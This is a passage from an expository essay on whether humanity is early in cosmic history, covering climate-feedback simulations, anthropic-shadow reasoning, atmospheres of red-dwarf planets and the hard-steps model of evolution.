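| Chance that a planet succeeds again after one success | 1.45% | 100% | 39% |

According to the University of Southampton's *Chance played a major role in keeping Earth fit for life* (2020), about 8,000 of the 8,710 planets that succeeded at least once did so in fewer than half of their runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than a tenth. Luck alone was not enough, however. Tyrrell also built a planet with no feedbacks, which failed in all 1,000 of its runs, while a planet with ideal feedbacks never failed.

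In all 37 variations of the model that Tyrrell tried, the results fell between what luck alone and stability alone would produce. Waltham was not surprised. He told Eos, an Earth science magazine, that the model includes both luck and stability and then shows that neither explains the results alone.

The 39% figure is not an estimate of Earth's own chances, because Tyrrell gave planets stabilising and destabilising feedbacks with equal probability, whereas weathering, a stabilising feedback, may well operate on most rocky planets with oceans and land. In the simulation, one success raises a planet's expected chance of success from 1.45% to 39%, so it is good evidence of helpful feedbacks but much weaker evidence that the planet was bound to succeed.

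In *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?*, Langbert and Apai (2026) started from more Earth-like planets, all with Earth's three main climate feedbacks. Weathering and the heat that a planet radiates to space stabilise the climate, while ice destabilises it by reflecting sunlight. Langbert and Apai then added a fourth feedback of random strength and ran more than 20,000 simulations, each covering 5 billion years.

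In the simulations with a brightening star, planets with a negligible fourth feedback spent about 40% of the time between −20 and 122 °C, the range in which known bacteria can be active. The strongest destabilising feedback cut this to about 13%, while an equally strong stabilising one left it at about 38%. Earth's remaining feedbacks are weak, so it is close to the best case, although the comparison leaves out the effects of life.

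The 40% is an average share of time, so it doesn't measure how many planets stay habitable without a break, and the model leaves out random disasters. Stabilising feedbacks can also make a climate less stable. *When Stabilizing Feedbacks Wreak Havoc in Habitable Planets* (Langbert, Apai and Malhotra, 2026) found that the climate tends to become chaotic when a strong stabilising feedback acts at the same temperatures as a strong destabilising one.

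### A calm planet or a calm era

All of this work is about whether Earth is calmer than most planets. If it is, civilisations are rare, but humanity is not necessarily early. Suppose that only one planet in 1,000 keeps a stable climate for long enough, regardless of when it formed. That would reduce the number of civilisations before and after ours by the same factor, so the proportion that came before us would stay the same.

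Climate would bear on whether humanity is early only if planets in general had calmer climates now than in the past. There is some evidence that Earth does. Ice last covered the planet more than 600 Myr ago. Arnscheidt and Rothman note that one of the ocean's stabilising feedbacks has worked faster since plankton with carbonate shells spread about 200 Myr ago. SciTechDaily reports that the cooling Hülse and Ridgwell describe should also be milder today because the air contains more oxygen.

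Other evidence points the opposite way. In the last few Myr the Earth has swung in and out of ice ages every few tens of thousands of years, a pattern missing from the rest of the 66 Myr record. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* (2026) treats the climate of the last 539 Myr as stable states with sharp changes between them, and links those changes to greater danger for life. Survivors would also find no fatal disaster in their past, however dangerous that past had been.

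Even a clear calming trend on Earth would not show that the universe had become calmer, because such changes depend on a planet's own age and history. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) suggests that oxygen could build up more slowly on other planets than it did here, or never. Apart from such differences, planets that formed earlier would tend to calm down earlier. Lineweaver's average Earth-like planet is 1.8 Gyr older than ours, so on Earth's schedule it would have reached our present stage 1.8 Gyr ago. Climate could make humanity early only if something steadied the climates of many planets at about the same cosmic date, much as Annis thought the decline of gamma-ray bursts had freed them all at once. Weathering, the evolution of life and the slow cooling of a planet's interior do not act on many planets at the same date.

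## What survivors can infer from a quiet past

Life on Earth has gone nearly 4 Gyr without a sterilisation, but this does not by itself show that sterilisations are rare, because a sterilised planet has nobody to study its history. Every civilisation will find that its own planet survived, whether most planets do or only one in a billion. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom gave an extreme example in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the long version of a note in *Nature*. They wrote that our survival is consistent with a typical region of space being destroyed every 10,000 years, since Earth might just have been very lucky.

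The same worry applies to the idea that humanity is early because the universe became calm only recently. If survivors look back on a calm period however dangerous the universe is, the calm in Earth's record may not be evidence that the universe became calmer.

### Earth's formation date as a clue

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when Earth formed as evidence because this selection effect does not bias it. If disasters often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. Earth formed 9.1 Gyr after the Big Bang, later than most planets like it.

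Their calculation assumes that disasters strike any region at random, on average once every *τ* Gyr, and that nothing can live there afterwards.

1. Let *f*(*t*) be the share of habitable planets that form at time *t* after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took it from the Milky Way model of Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson.
2. If observers need a further time *s* to evolve, the region has to last for *t* + *s*. The chance of that is e^(−(*t*+*s*)/*τ*), which equals e^(−*t*/*τ*) × e^(−*s*/*τ*).
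3. The factor containing *s* is the same for every planet, whenever it formed, so it cancels. Nobody has to know how long evolution takes.
4. The share of observers whose planets formed at time *t* is therefore proportional to *f*(*t*) e^(−*t*/*τ*).

This strongly favours early planets, as a simplified case shows. Suppose equal numbers of habitable planets formed in each Gyr from 4 to 10 Gyr after the Big Bang.

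| Average time between disasters (*τ*) | Share of observers whose planets formed as late as Earth or later |
|---|---|
| no disasters | 15% |
| 10 Gyr | 11% |
| 2.5 Gyr | 4% |
| 1.6 Gyr | 2% |
| 1.1 Gyr | 0.5% |

Tegmark and Bostrom used more realistic formation dates, which make the last three shares 5%, 1% and 0.1%. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less often than about once per billion years.

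They needed this argument mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Other exotic disasters would leave evidence. If something often turned planets into black holes, for example, it would probably have happened to one of Earth's neighbours, and astronomers would notice the effect on the other planets' orbits. Vacuum decay would give no warning, because it would arrive as fast as the light that revealed it. The bound may even be too cautious for vacuum decay. The astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out that the number of places from which a bubble could have reached us grows steeply with time, which makes a late date like Earth's even less likely if decay is common.

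The bound does not apply to the dangers that might have held civilisations back. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent explained why in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. The factor e^(−*t*/*τ*) includes the danger before the planet existed, which makes sense only if the danger can prevent a planet from forming as easily as it can destroy one. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that has not formed, and a supernova or gamma-ray burst cannot sterilise one before it has life. For these dangers only the time *s* matters, and a planet's chance of lasting that long is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is no evidence about the danger. The same is true of dangers peculiar to one planet, such as an unstable climate.

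Tegmark and Bostrom did not rely on the formula to estimate the rates of supernovae and bursts, since astronomers can measure those. But they presented the bound as covering every natural disaster that permanently sterilises a planet, and Kent's objection shows that this claim is too broad.

They also assumed a constant rate, allowing for changes of about 10%. If a danger strikes only existing planets and fades over time, the effect goes the other way, because planets that form late miss the worst of it. Survivors should then tend to live on planets that formed late, so Earth's formation date is compatible with a very violent early universe.

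### The anthropic shadow

Estimates of the risk of rare disasters often start from the number in the geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this method makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because some of them would have left nobody to read the record. They use "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that observers cannot see for this reason.

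Their basic model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption in the last million years. It happens with probability *P*, and if it does, humanity survives with probability *Q*. Take *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. The other 500 planets have no eruption. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

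*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The true probability of 0.5 is 5.5 times as high as one in eleven, and Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If nobody ever survives the catastrophe, every observer has a clean record whatever *P* is, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record deserves no confidence as a guide to the risk. In the lecture notes *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg describes the result as a paradox in which the deadlier a disaster is, the safer the world looks to its survivors.

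The anthropic shadow should be strongest for recent events. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 Myr ago left time for life to recover and humans to evolve, whereas the same impact 1 Myr ago might not have. If an asteroid 100 km across had struck in the last million years, we would not exist. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the known impact craters by size and age and, as they expected, found none that were both very large and very recent. This is weak evidence for the shadow, since very large impacts are rare anyway.

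Some records are unaffected by the anthropic shadow. Craters on the Moon do not depend on whether anyone on Earth survived, although most of the large ones formed during an unusual period of bombardment about 4 Gyr ago and few have been dated precisely. Astronomers also count supernovae and gamma-ray bursts in other galaxies, where the explosions could not have harmed us. The shadow is therefore a much bigger problem for estimating the rates of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and climate disasters than for estimating those of cosmic explosions.

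### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that it should change anyone's estimate of the risk. One in eleven is the probability of an eruption in the record, given that *P* is 0.5 and that people survived. Someone estimating *P* from the record has to reason in the opposite direction, from the evidence to *P*. That evidence includes human survival, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas argues that this effect exactly offsets the shadow.

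His argument concerns a long record, so suppose that people look back over 11 periods of a million years each and find one eruption. They still know that *Q* is 0.1. They would estimate *P* at one in eleven per period without correction, and at one half with the correction suggested by the shadow. The probabilities of their evidence under each estimate are as follows.

| Evidence | If *P* is 1/11 | If *P* is 1/2 | Odds |
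|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 280 to 1 for 1/11 |
| The record has exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 10% | 39% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods fits a *P* of one half better. But the top row matters too, because surviving that long would have been extraordinarily unlikely if *P* were one half. Thomas compares ignoring the top row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

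The combined odds of 72 to 1 are the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses. This is because, once you know that there was one eruption, the chance that people survived it is 0.1 whatever *P* is, so their survival adds no further evidence about *P*. The uncorrected frequency is therefore the best estimate, and it becomes more reliable as the record grows longer.

Thomas treats certain death in the same way. If every eruption is fatal and 1,000 periods have passed without one, eruptions are probably very rare, just as a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row is probably strongly biased towards tails. An estimate of exactly zero for the chance of an eruption or of heads would be too low, but for a reason unrelated to observers.

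Much of the shadow's appeal comes from analogies with biased samples, such as Bostrom's net that lets small fish escape. Thomas replies that the bias depends on how the sample came about. If you seek out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because you picked them for having lived so long. If you had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it. We can't tell from an analogy alone which of these cases Earth resembles.

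Thomas's main argument for treating Earth like the young people uses an imaginary Martian, Jill, whose planet has no dangerous eruptions. Jill studies Earth's record and estimates *P* in the ordinary way. She would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so no anthropic shadow affects her estimate. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about both planets. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be more likely on one value of *P* than on another. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

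Thomas finds the same oversight in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times as likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million as it is if the risk is 7 in 100,000. Humans may have needed a long time to become capable of studying their own past, and the 2019 paper corrects for this by assuming that they reached that point. If they needed the full 200,000 years, the corrected calculation treats every extinction rate as equally plausible. But reaching that point required surviving, so assuming it discards the evidence that their survival provides. Thomas includes that evidence and recovers the original estimate.

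He makes the same change to Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, in which they assume that observers evolved. The probability that our region of space would last 13.7 Gyr is e^(−13.7/*τ*). This falls to 5% when *τ* is about 4.5 Gyr, so Thomas gets a stronger bound from survival alone than the 2.5 Gyr that Tegmark and Bostrom got at the same confidence level. His method also works for the dangers that Kent raised. If life on Earth has lasted 3.9 Gyr, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any danger that sterilises planets like ours more often than about once every 1.3 Gyr.

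### A safe world and a dangerous one

The disagreement is easiest to see with only two possibilities. In a safe world, a planet like Earth is certain to survive until it has observers, while in a dangerous world its chance of doing so is 0.1. You start out thinking the two worlds are equally likely, and then you notice that Earth has survived.

If you take it for granted that observers exist, survival is certain in both worlds, so it is not evidence for either and the probability of the safe world stays at 50%. If you treat survival as something that might not have happened, it is ten times as likely in the safe world, and the probability of that world rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

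Each answer depends on an assumption about observers, and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) can support either answer. The table shows the odds under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Odds for the safe world |
|---|---|
| The worlds are equally likely even once you take the existence of observers for granted | 1 to 1 |
| Earth's survival is an ordinary chance event (Thomas) | 10 to 1 |
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | 10 to 1 |
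| SSA, one planet in the universe | 10 to 1 |
| SSA, a vast number of planets, disasters strike before observers evolve | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, a vast number of planets, disasters strike halfway through each civilisation's history | 5.5 to 1 |

SIA gives odds of 10 to 1 for the safe world because it has, on average, ten times as many observers in your situation. SSA gives the same answer for a single planet, because the dangerous world would have no observers nine times out of ten, and you know there is at least one.

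With a vast number of planets, though, both worlds are sure to have observers somewhere. If disasters strike before observers evolve, every observer in either world lives on a planet that survived, so finding yourself on one is no evidence of which world you are in, and the anthropic shadow is complete. If disasters strike halfway through each civilisation's history, half of all observers in the safe world live after the danger, but only one in eleven in the dangerous world. Finding yourself after the danger then favours the safe world by 5.5 to 1.

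In comments on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which introduced Thomas's paper, Trammell showed that SSA and SIA agree exactly for a single planet that lasts at most two periods. Trammell argued that to get no update there, you would have to pick a moment in history first and then a world with someone alive at that moment, a rule that nobody seems to defend. Lukas Finnveden replied that part of the shadow returns under SSA when there are several planets, but expected the effect to be small unless the reference class contains only people who live after the danger has passed. For ancient sterilisations, however, the reference class always meets this condition, because nobody lived before them.

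One way to remove the shadow in the example, even under SSA, is to add a large population that the danger cannot affect. Survivors are then a smaller share of all observers in the dangerous world, and the odds rise back towards 10 to 1. Jill the Martian is one of these unaffected observers, so her example does not test the case in which every observer in the universe is a survivor.

The other change is to put safe and dangerous planets in the same universe. If there are equal numbers of each, ten out of every eleven surviving planets are safe, and every rule gives odds of 10 to 1 that yours is safe. The rules therefore give different answers only about dangers that are the same for everyone. Under any of the rules, Earth's survival is good evidence that its climate is more stable than that of most planets, but whether it is also evidence that the universe as a whole is safe depends on the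 rule.

Thomas does not claim to avoid this choice. People normally match their confidence in an event to its known chance, and Thomas thinks they should do so here without first asking how the event affects the number of observers. Under SSA that can be wrong, because learning which person you are favours worlds with fewer people. Thomas finds it more sensible to give up SSA's starting point, the imaginary state of not knowing who you are, than to let every judgement about coins or volcanoes depend on it. That preference is reasonable, but it concerns how to reason, so Earth's geological record cannot confirm it.

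### What the recent calm shows

How much we can infer from a quiet period in Earth's record depends on whether the kind of disaster in question would have prevented us from existing.

| Kind of disaster | Would it have prevented us? | What survivors find, however dangerous the past | What counts as evidence under every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setback from which life recovered long ago | No | Traces at the true rate | The whole record |
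| A setback that restarts the evolution of intelligence | Only if it was recent | A quiet period at the end of the record | The record before the quiet period, and any quiet time beyond what evolution needed |
| A sterilisation | At any time | No sterilisation at all | Nothing, if the danger is the same everywhere |

Setbacks that restart evolution could create a false impression that the universe has recently calmed down. Suppose intelligence needs 200 Myr without a gamma-ray burst, as Annis assumes, but bursts strike each planet at a constant average rate of one every 30 Myr. Only about one planet in 800 would have had no burst in the last 200 Myr, but every planet with a new civilisation would be among them. A new civilisation's geologists might find signs of frequent bursts up to 200 Myr ago and none since. They could easily conclude that the danger had faded, although the burst rate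 had not changed.

By Annis's figures, the average interval between bursts has grown to 220 Myr, so a 200 Myr lull now has about a 40% chance of occurring. If we treat the lull as an ordinary chance event, it favours a declining danger over a constant one by about 300 to 1. If we instead take the existence of observers as given, the lull is not evidence for either.

Both approaches count any part of the lull that evolution did not need as evidence. If intelligence can appear after 100 Myr without a burst but usually takes much longer, survivors in a constantly dangerous universe should mostly have arisen soon after the first 100 Myr. The chance of a further 100 Myr without a burst is about 4% in that universe, compared with 63% if the average interval between bursts has grown to 220 Myr. This favours a real decline in the burst rate by about 18 to 1, without any assumption about how to treat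 survival.

Earth's record of mass extinctions is less misleading than this suggests. Life recovered from them within tens of Myr, so the anthropic shadow should cover only the most recent part of the record. Our ancestors survived at least five major extinctions in the last 540 Myr, the latest 66 Myr ago. The older ones are ordinary evidence of how often such events happen, except for events too severe for our ancestors to have survived.

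The evidence that cosmic explosions have become rarer comes from distant galaxies, and astronomers would see the same history there however lucky or unlucky Earth had been. Observer selection therefore doesn't explain the calm that followed the violent early universe. Survivors may still misjudge how much the violence mattered. If life on their planet came through every nearby supernova, the planet may be typical or one of the few where life recovered, and they can't tell which from its history alone.

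### Are survivors' worlds fragile?

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors argue that a planet which survived by luck may also be fragile. They compare it to an overinflated balloon that has not burst yet but that a pin could burst at any moment.

Even if Earth has survived this long only by extreme luck, it need not be in imminent danger. If something sterilised planets like Earth at random, with a half-life of 100 Myr, Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 Gyr would have been one in 2^45, or about one in 35 trillion, yet we could still expect it to last another 100 Myr or so. With a half-life of 10 Myr, the chance would have been one in 10^135, and we would still have about 10 Myr left. Both times are much longer than the few thousand years our civilisation may need to settle other planets.

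Turchin is more worried about disasters that need a trigger. In these, strain builds up over time until it is released at a threshold, and human actions bring that threshold nearer. Survivors cannot learn where the threshold lies, because the planets that crossed it have no observers. Turchin's main example is a moist greenhouse, a hot and humid climate with an average temperature of about 60 °C. Earth has been up to 15 °C warmer than today without entering one, which would put the threshold between 15 and 45 °C of warming. Turchin argues that we should divide this by about ten to allow for our luck in surviving. That gives 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which people could reach this century.

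The objection from SIA is that most observers live where survival is easy. If all 100 planets in one group survive but only one of 100 in another does, a survivor is 100 times as likely to come from the first group. Turchin replies that dangerous planets may be far more numerous. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and only 10 are sure to survive, about 100 of the dangerous planets will survive alongside the 10 safe ones, so most survivors will have been lucky.

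The arithmetic is right, but survival is still informative. In this example, taking it into account raises the probability that a planet is safe from 0.1% to 9%, a factor of about 90. Survivors are probably on a dangerous planet only because Turchin assumed that nearly all planets are dangerous. In Tyrrell's simulation, survival was also informative but far from conclusive.

A planet's luck in avoiding disasters does not imply that it is fragile. If asteroids strike at random, a planet that has escaped them for a long time is no more likely to be hit next year than any other planet with the same rate of impacts. Turchin agrees, and excludes asteroid impacts and gamma-ray bursts from his argument because people could do little to trigger them. The argument applies only to disasters for which strain accumulates, and evidence of that strain has to come from climate science or geology, because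 the fact that observers must be survivors does not show that it exists.

The weakest step is the division by ten, which assumes that Earth had about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving. That chance amounts to ten half-lives, so the time left is about a tenth as long as the past. A commenter on Turchin's post applied the same formula to a period 250 Myr ago, when Earth was about 18 °C warmer than now. The average margin left is 2.6 °C of warming if the survival chance was one in 1,000, but 26 °C if it was one half. Turchin defended one in 1,000 only as a reasonable guess.

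Turchin had cited a climate simulation for a threshold only 4 °C away. The same commenter noticed that the simulation started from a planet 6 °C warmer than Earth, and Turchin then recalculated the threshold at about 9 or 10 °C above the pre-industrial temperature.

Turchin's better argument for caution is that Earth's past is a poor guide to conditions that have never occurred. Carbon dioxide is rising faster now than in earlier warm periods, and there may be more frozen methane that could thaw. This argument does not depend on observer selection, so Jill the Martian, who would exist whatever had happened on Earth, would have just as much reason to be careful.

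## Why humanity looks early against the future of the universe

Even in a perfectly safe universe, it would be puzzling that humanity appeared so early, because most of the time in which planets can be habitable lies ahead. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 Gyr in all. Red dwarfs, the smallest stars, last up to a thousand times as long and far outnumber stars like the Sun. If their planets can produce civilisations, ours may have arisen before nearly all the others, even if many arose earlier.

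### Habitable time around small stars

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated how likely life is at each date, from the first stars to the death of the last ones. Their formula is

d*P*/d*t* = (1/*N*) ∫∫ *ξ*(*m*) *ρ*(*t*′) *η*(*m*) *p* *g*(*t* − *t*′, *m*) d*m* d*t*′

It adds up all the stars that have formed by date *t*, using these ingredients:

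- *ξ*(*m*) is the share of new stars that have mass *m*.
- *ρ*(*t*′) is the rate of star formation at each earlier date *t*′, extended into the future until galaxies run out of gas.
- *η*(*m*) is the chance that a star has an Earth-sized planet in its habitable zone.
- *p* is the chance that life arises on such a planet.
- *g* is 1 while the star still shines and 0 once it has died.
- *N* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

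Measurements of *η* are rough and nobody has measured *p*, so Loeb and colleagues assumed that each has the same value for every star. Both then cancel out, and the result depends mostly on how long stars live. Their approximate formula for stellar lifetimes gives these figures.

| Mass of the star (Sun = 1) | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 Gyr |
| 0.5 | 86 Gyr |
| 0.25 | 970 Gyr |
| 0.12 (Proxima Centauri, the nearest star) | 4,600 Gyr |
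| 0.08 (the smallest that burns hydrogen) | 10,700 Gyr |

Loeb and colleagues found that when they counted stars of every mass, the probability of life peaked about 10 trillion years from now, at roughly a thousand times its value for stars like the Sun. When they counted only stars close to the Sun's mass, the peak fell at the present day. Including stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass moved the peak about a hundred times further into the future. If life can exist around a star like Proxima Centauri, only about 0.1% of the probability lies before today.

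Loeb and colleagues plotted the probability for equal ratios of time, so the stretch from 5 to 10 trillion years counts as one interval, just like the stretch from 5 to 10 billion years. The probability peaks at 10 trillion years because the later intervals are so much longer, even though the number of habitable planets falls every year after star formation ends, as stars die and no new ones replace them.

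The formula also weights each planet by its lifetime, so one that lasts 100 times as long as Earth counts 100 times as much. That is a fair way to measure the total amount of life, but the number of civilisations may not be proportional to a planet's lifetime.

Loeb and colleagues left out gamma-ray bursts and quasars. Including them would make humanity look even earlier, because they would reduce habitable time mainly in the past.

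### Why the Sun is not a red dwarf

If life is typically found around small stars, it is odd that we orbit a large one. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, tried to measure how odd. They used the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all past, present and future observers in the reference class, to compare Sun-like stars with red dwarfs and with orange dwarfs, which are between the two in size. They weighted each type by its share of all stars and the width of its habitable zone, and then by its lifetime to cover the whole future.

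| | Sun-like stars | Orange dwarfs | Red dwarfs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all stars | 7% | 12% | 77% |
| Width of habitable zone (Earth–Sun distance = 1) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Assumed lifetime | 10 Gyr | 100 Gyr | 10,000 Gyr |
| Share of inhabited planets today | 29% | 20% | 51% |
| Share across all time | 0.06% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Share across all time if red dwarfs are lifeless | 13% | 87% | none |

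Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the odds of finding ourselves around a red dwarf rather than a Sun-like star at 0.16 to 1 today and 160 to 1 across all time. They conclude that our position had about a 1 in 100 chance, which makes it no more unusual than having red hair.

Those odds compare one red dwarf with one Sun-like star, so they leave out the fact that there are eleven times as many red dwarfs. An observer working out what kind of star to expect needs the shares in the table, which favour red dwarfs by about 1.8 to 1 today and 1,800 to 1 across all time. Our position is therefore closer to a 1 in 1,800 chance. This somewhat overstates how unusual we are, because only the smallest red dwarfs last 10,000 Gyr, but it is close to the 0.1% that Loeb and colleagues found.

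The result is milder if a star's chance of hosting life grows with the total entropy (roughly, disorder) it produces over its lifetime. In that case, according to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), 1 in 50 civilisations would orbit a star as large as the Sun. The suggested explanation is that life cannot thrive on planets that always keep the same side towards their star, that photosynthesis needs yellow light, or both.

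Both calculations suggest that something about red dwarfs prevents observers from evolving. Loeb and colleagues also infer that if life near the Sun is typical, conditions around small stars must be dangerous for life. Astronomers have begun to check this directly.

### Whether planets of red dwarfs keep their air

A planet has to orbit close to a red dwarf to be warm enough for liquid water, and at that distance flares and strong X-ray and ultraviolet radiation can strip away its atmosphere. The star is also much brighter when young, which may boil off the planet's water before life can start.

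The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) can test whether a planet has an atmosphere by measuring how much light disappears when the planet passes behind its star. The drop shows how much heat the planet's day side emits. A bare rock quickly re-radiates the starlight it absorbs, so its day side glows brightly. An atmosphere carries some of the heat to the night side, and any carbon dioxide in it absorbs some of the rest.

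*Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (Rathcke and Buchhave, 2026) reports that such measurements have "overwhelmingly" matched dark, bare rock. The most intriguing exception is LHS 1478 b, whose day side is unusually faint. There are also tentative signs of volcanic gas around L 98-59 b.

The best-studied case is TRAPPIST-1, a red dwarf about 40 light-years away with seven Earth-sized planets. *First JWST thermal phase curves of temperate terrestrial exoplanets* (2025) reports no thick atmosphere around the two innermost, b and c. Rathcke and Buchhave then looked for gases in starlight passing the edge of planet c and effectively ruled out a clear atmosphere of pure carbon dioxide with even a tenth of Earth's surface pressure.

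This evidence comes mainly from planets that are too hot for life. TRAPPIST-1 b receives four times as much starlight as Earth, and TRAPPIST-1 c twice as much, according to *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025). *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) counts only nine planets below 700 K (427 °C) with published measurements of this kind. If one such planet in ten kept its air, there would still be a 39% chance (0.9^9) that all nine were bare.

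Planets in the habitable zone are harder to study, and *Veiled in Starlight* (2026) lists only six rocky ones that JWST can examine. Astronomers have ruled out a light atmosphere of hydrogen and helium on one of them, TRAPPIST-1 e, but *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) describes the state of the outer planets as otherwise unknown. *Atmospheric Reconnaissance of TRAPPIST-1 f with JWST NIRISS SOSS* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether any planet in the system could have kept a significant atmosphere.

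For a few weeks in 2026, LHS 1140 b looked like the first clear success. The planet has 5.6 times Earth's mass and receives 42% as much starlight as Earth. In July, *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (Cherubim, Vissapragada and colleagues, 2026) reported that helium absorbed 1.24% of the star's light at one wavelength as the planet crossed in front of it in 2024. The team saw no helium absorption in 2025 and suggested that the escape varies.

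Bennett, Gascón and colleagues examined four crossings between 2023 and 2026 in *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* (August 2026). All four observations were sensitive enough to show a signal the size of the original detection, and none did. Bennett and colleagues think that detection may have been spurious, although the helium could still be there if it is visible in fewer than about half of crossings. *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026) and *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b* (2026), two separate analyses, also count against a steady escape of helium. The planet may still have a heavier atmosphere that does not leak helium.

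Heavier planets with less exposure to radiation should keep their atmospheres more easily. *An Evolving Cosmic Shoreline and Sandbar Bounding the Rocky Airless Valley* (2026) says that cooler planets have mostly turned out to be bare rocks, with a handful of tentative detections of atmospheres, but argues that temperate planets far enough from their stars can hold on to gases from their interiors. A 500-hour JWST survey is now enlarging the sample, and *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) covers its first target.

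The survey would have to find a very strong pattern to remove the puzzle. In Haqq-Misra and colleagues' calculation, red dwarfs would still outweigh Sun-like stars by about 18 to 1 across all time if only one red-dwarf planet in 100 were habitable. If none were, orange dwarfs would still outweigh Sun-like stars by about 7 to 1.

### The hard-steps law

The puzzle becomes much larger if intelligence usually evolves very slowly, as Carter proposed in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, Carter argued, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the life of a star. He concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

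On this view, the path to intelligence includes at least one hard step, an evolutionary transition expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ.

1. Suppose that a step takes a time *a* on average and can happen at any moment with equal probability. The chance that it happens within time *T* is 1 − e^(−*T*/*a*). If *a* is much longer than *T*, this is very close to *T*/*a*. For example, a step that takes 100 Gyr on average has a 4.9% chance of happening within 5 Gyr, and *T*/*a* gives 5%.
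2. Now suppose that there are two steps, with average times *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the second can start only after the first. If the first happens at time *s*, the second has *T* − *s* left. Adding up the possibilities for every *s* gives ∫(1/*a*₁)((*T* − *s*)/*a*₂) d*s* = *T*²/(2*a*₁*a*₂).
3. Each further step requires another integration, which raises the power of *T* by one. For *n* steps, the chance is *T*^*n*/(*n*! *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ).

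Nobody knows the values of *a*, but they are the same for short-lived and long-lived planets, so they cancel when we compare the two. The chance of completing all the steps grows as *T*^*n*. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

Medical researchers have used the same model for cancer since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the risk of cancer rises as a power of age.

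The model also offers a way to estimate *n*. On the rare planets that complete every step, the steps tend to be evenly spaced over the available time, even if some are much harder than others, because each step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in such a short time. Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth has about 5.4 Gyr available. Life appeared about 0.4 Gyr after the start, which suggests about 12 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 Gyr left, which suggests about 4. They use 6 as a cautious middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

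Two gaps are too few to determine the number of steps. Under the model, gaps of these lengths are most likely with six or seven steps. Compared with six steps, they are about half as likely with three and about 60% as likely with twelve.

### How early today is

Hanson and colleagues used the law to calculate when civilisations should arrive over the whole history of the universe. For each date, they added up all the stars born before it, counting only planets still habitable at that star's age. They weighted each star by its age to the power *n* − 1, because a chance proportional to *T*^*n* increases at a rate proportional to *T*^(*n* − 1). Today's rank is the share of all arrivals that come before 13.8 Gyr.

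The answer depends on how long the longest-lived planets stay habitable, so they tried a range of limits.

| Hard steps | Longest time a planet stays habitable | Civilisations that arrive before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Gyr | less than 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | less than 10% |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | less than 8.4%, or 12.4% if larger stars are much better hosts |
| more than 1.5 | over 1,000 Gyr | less than 1% |

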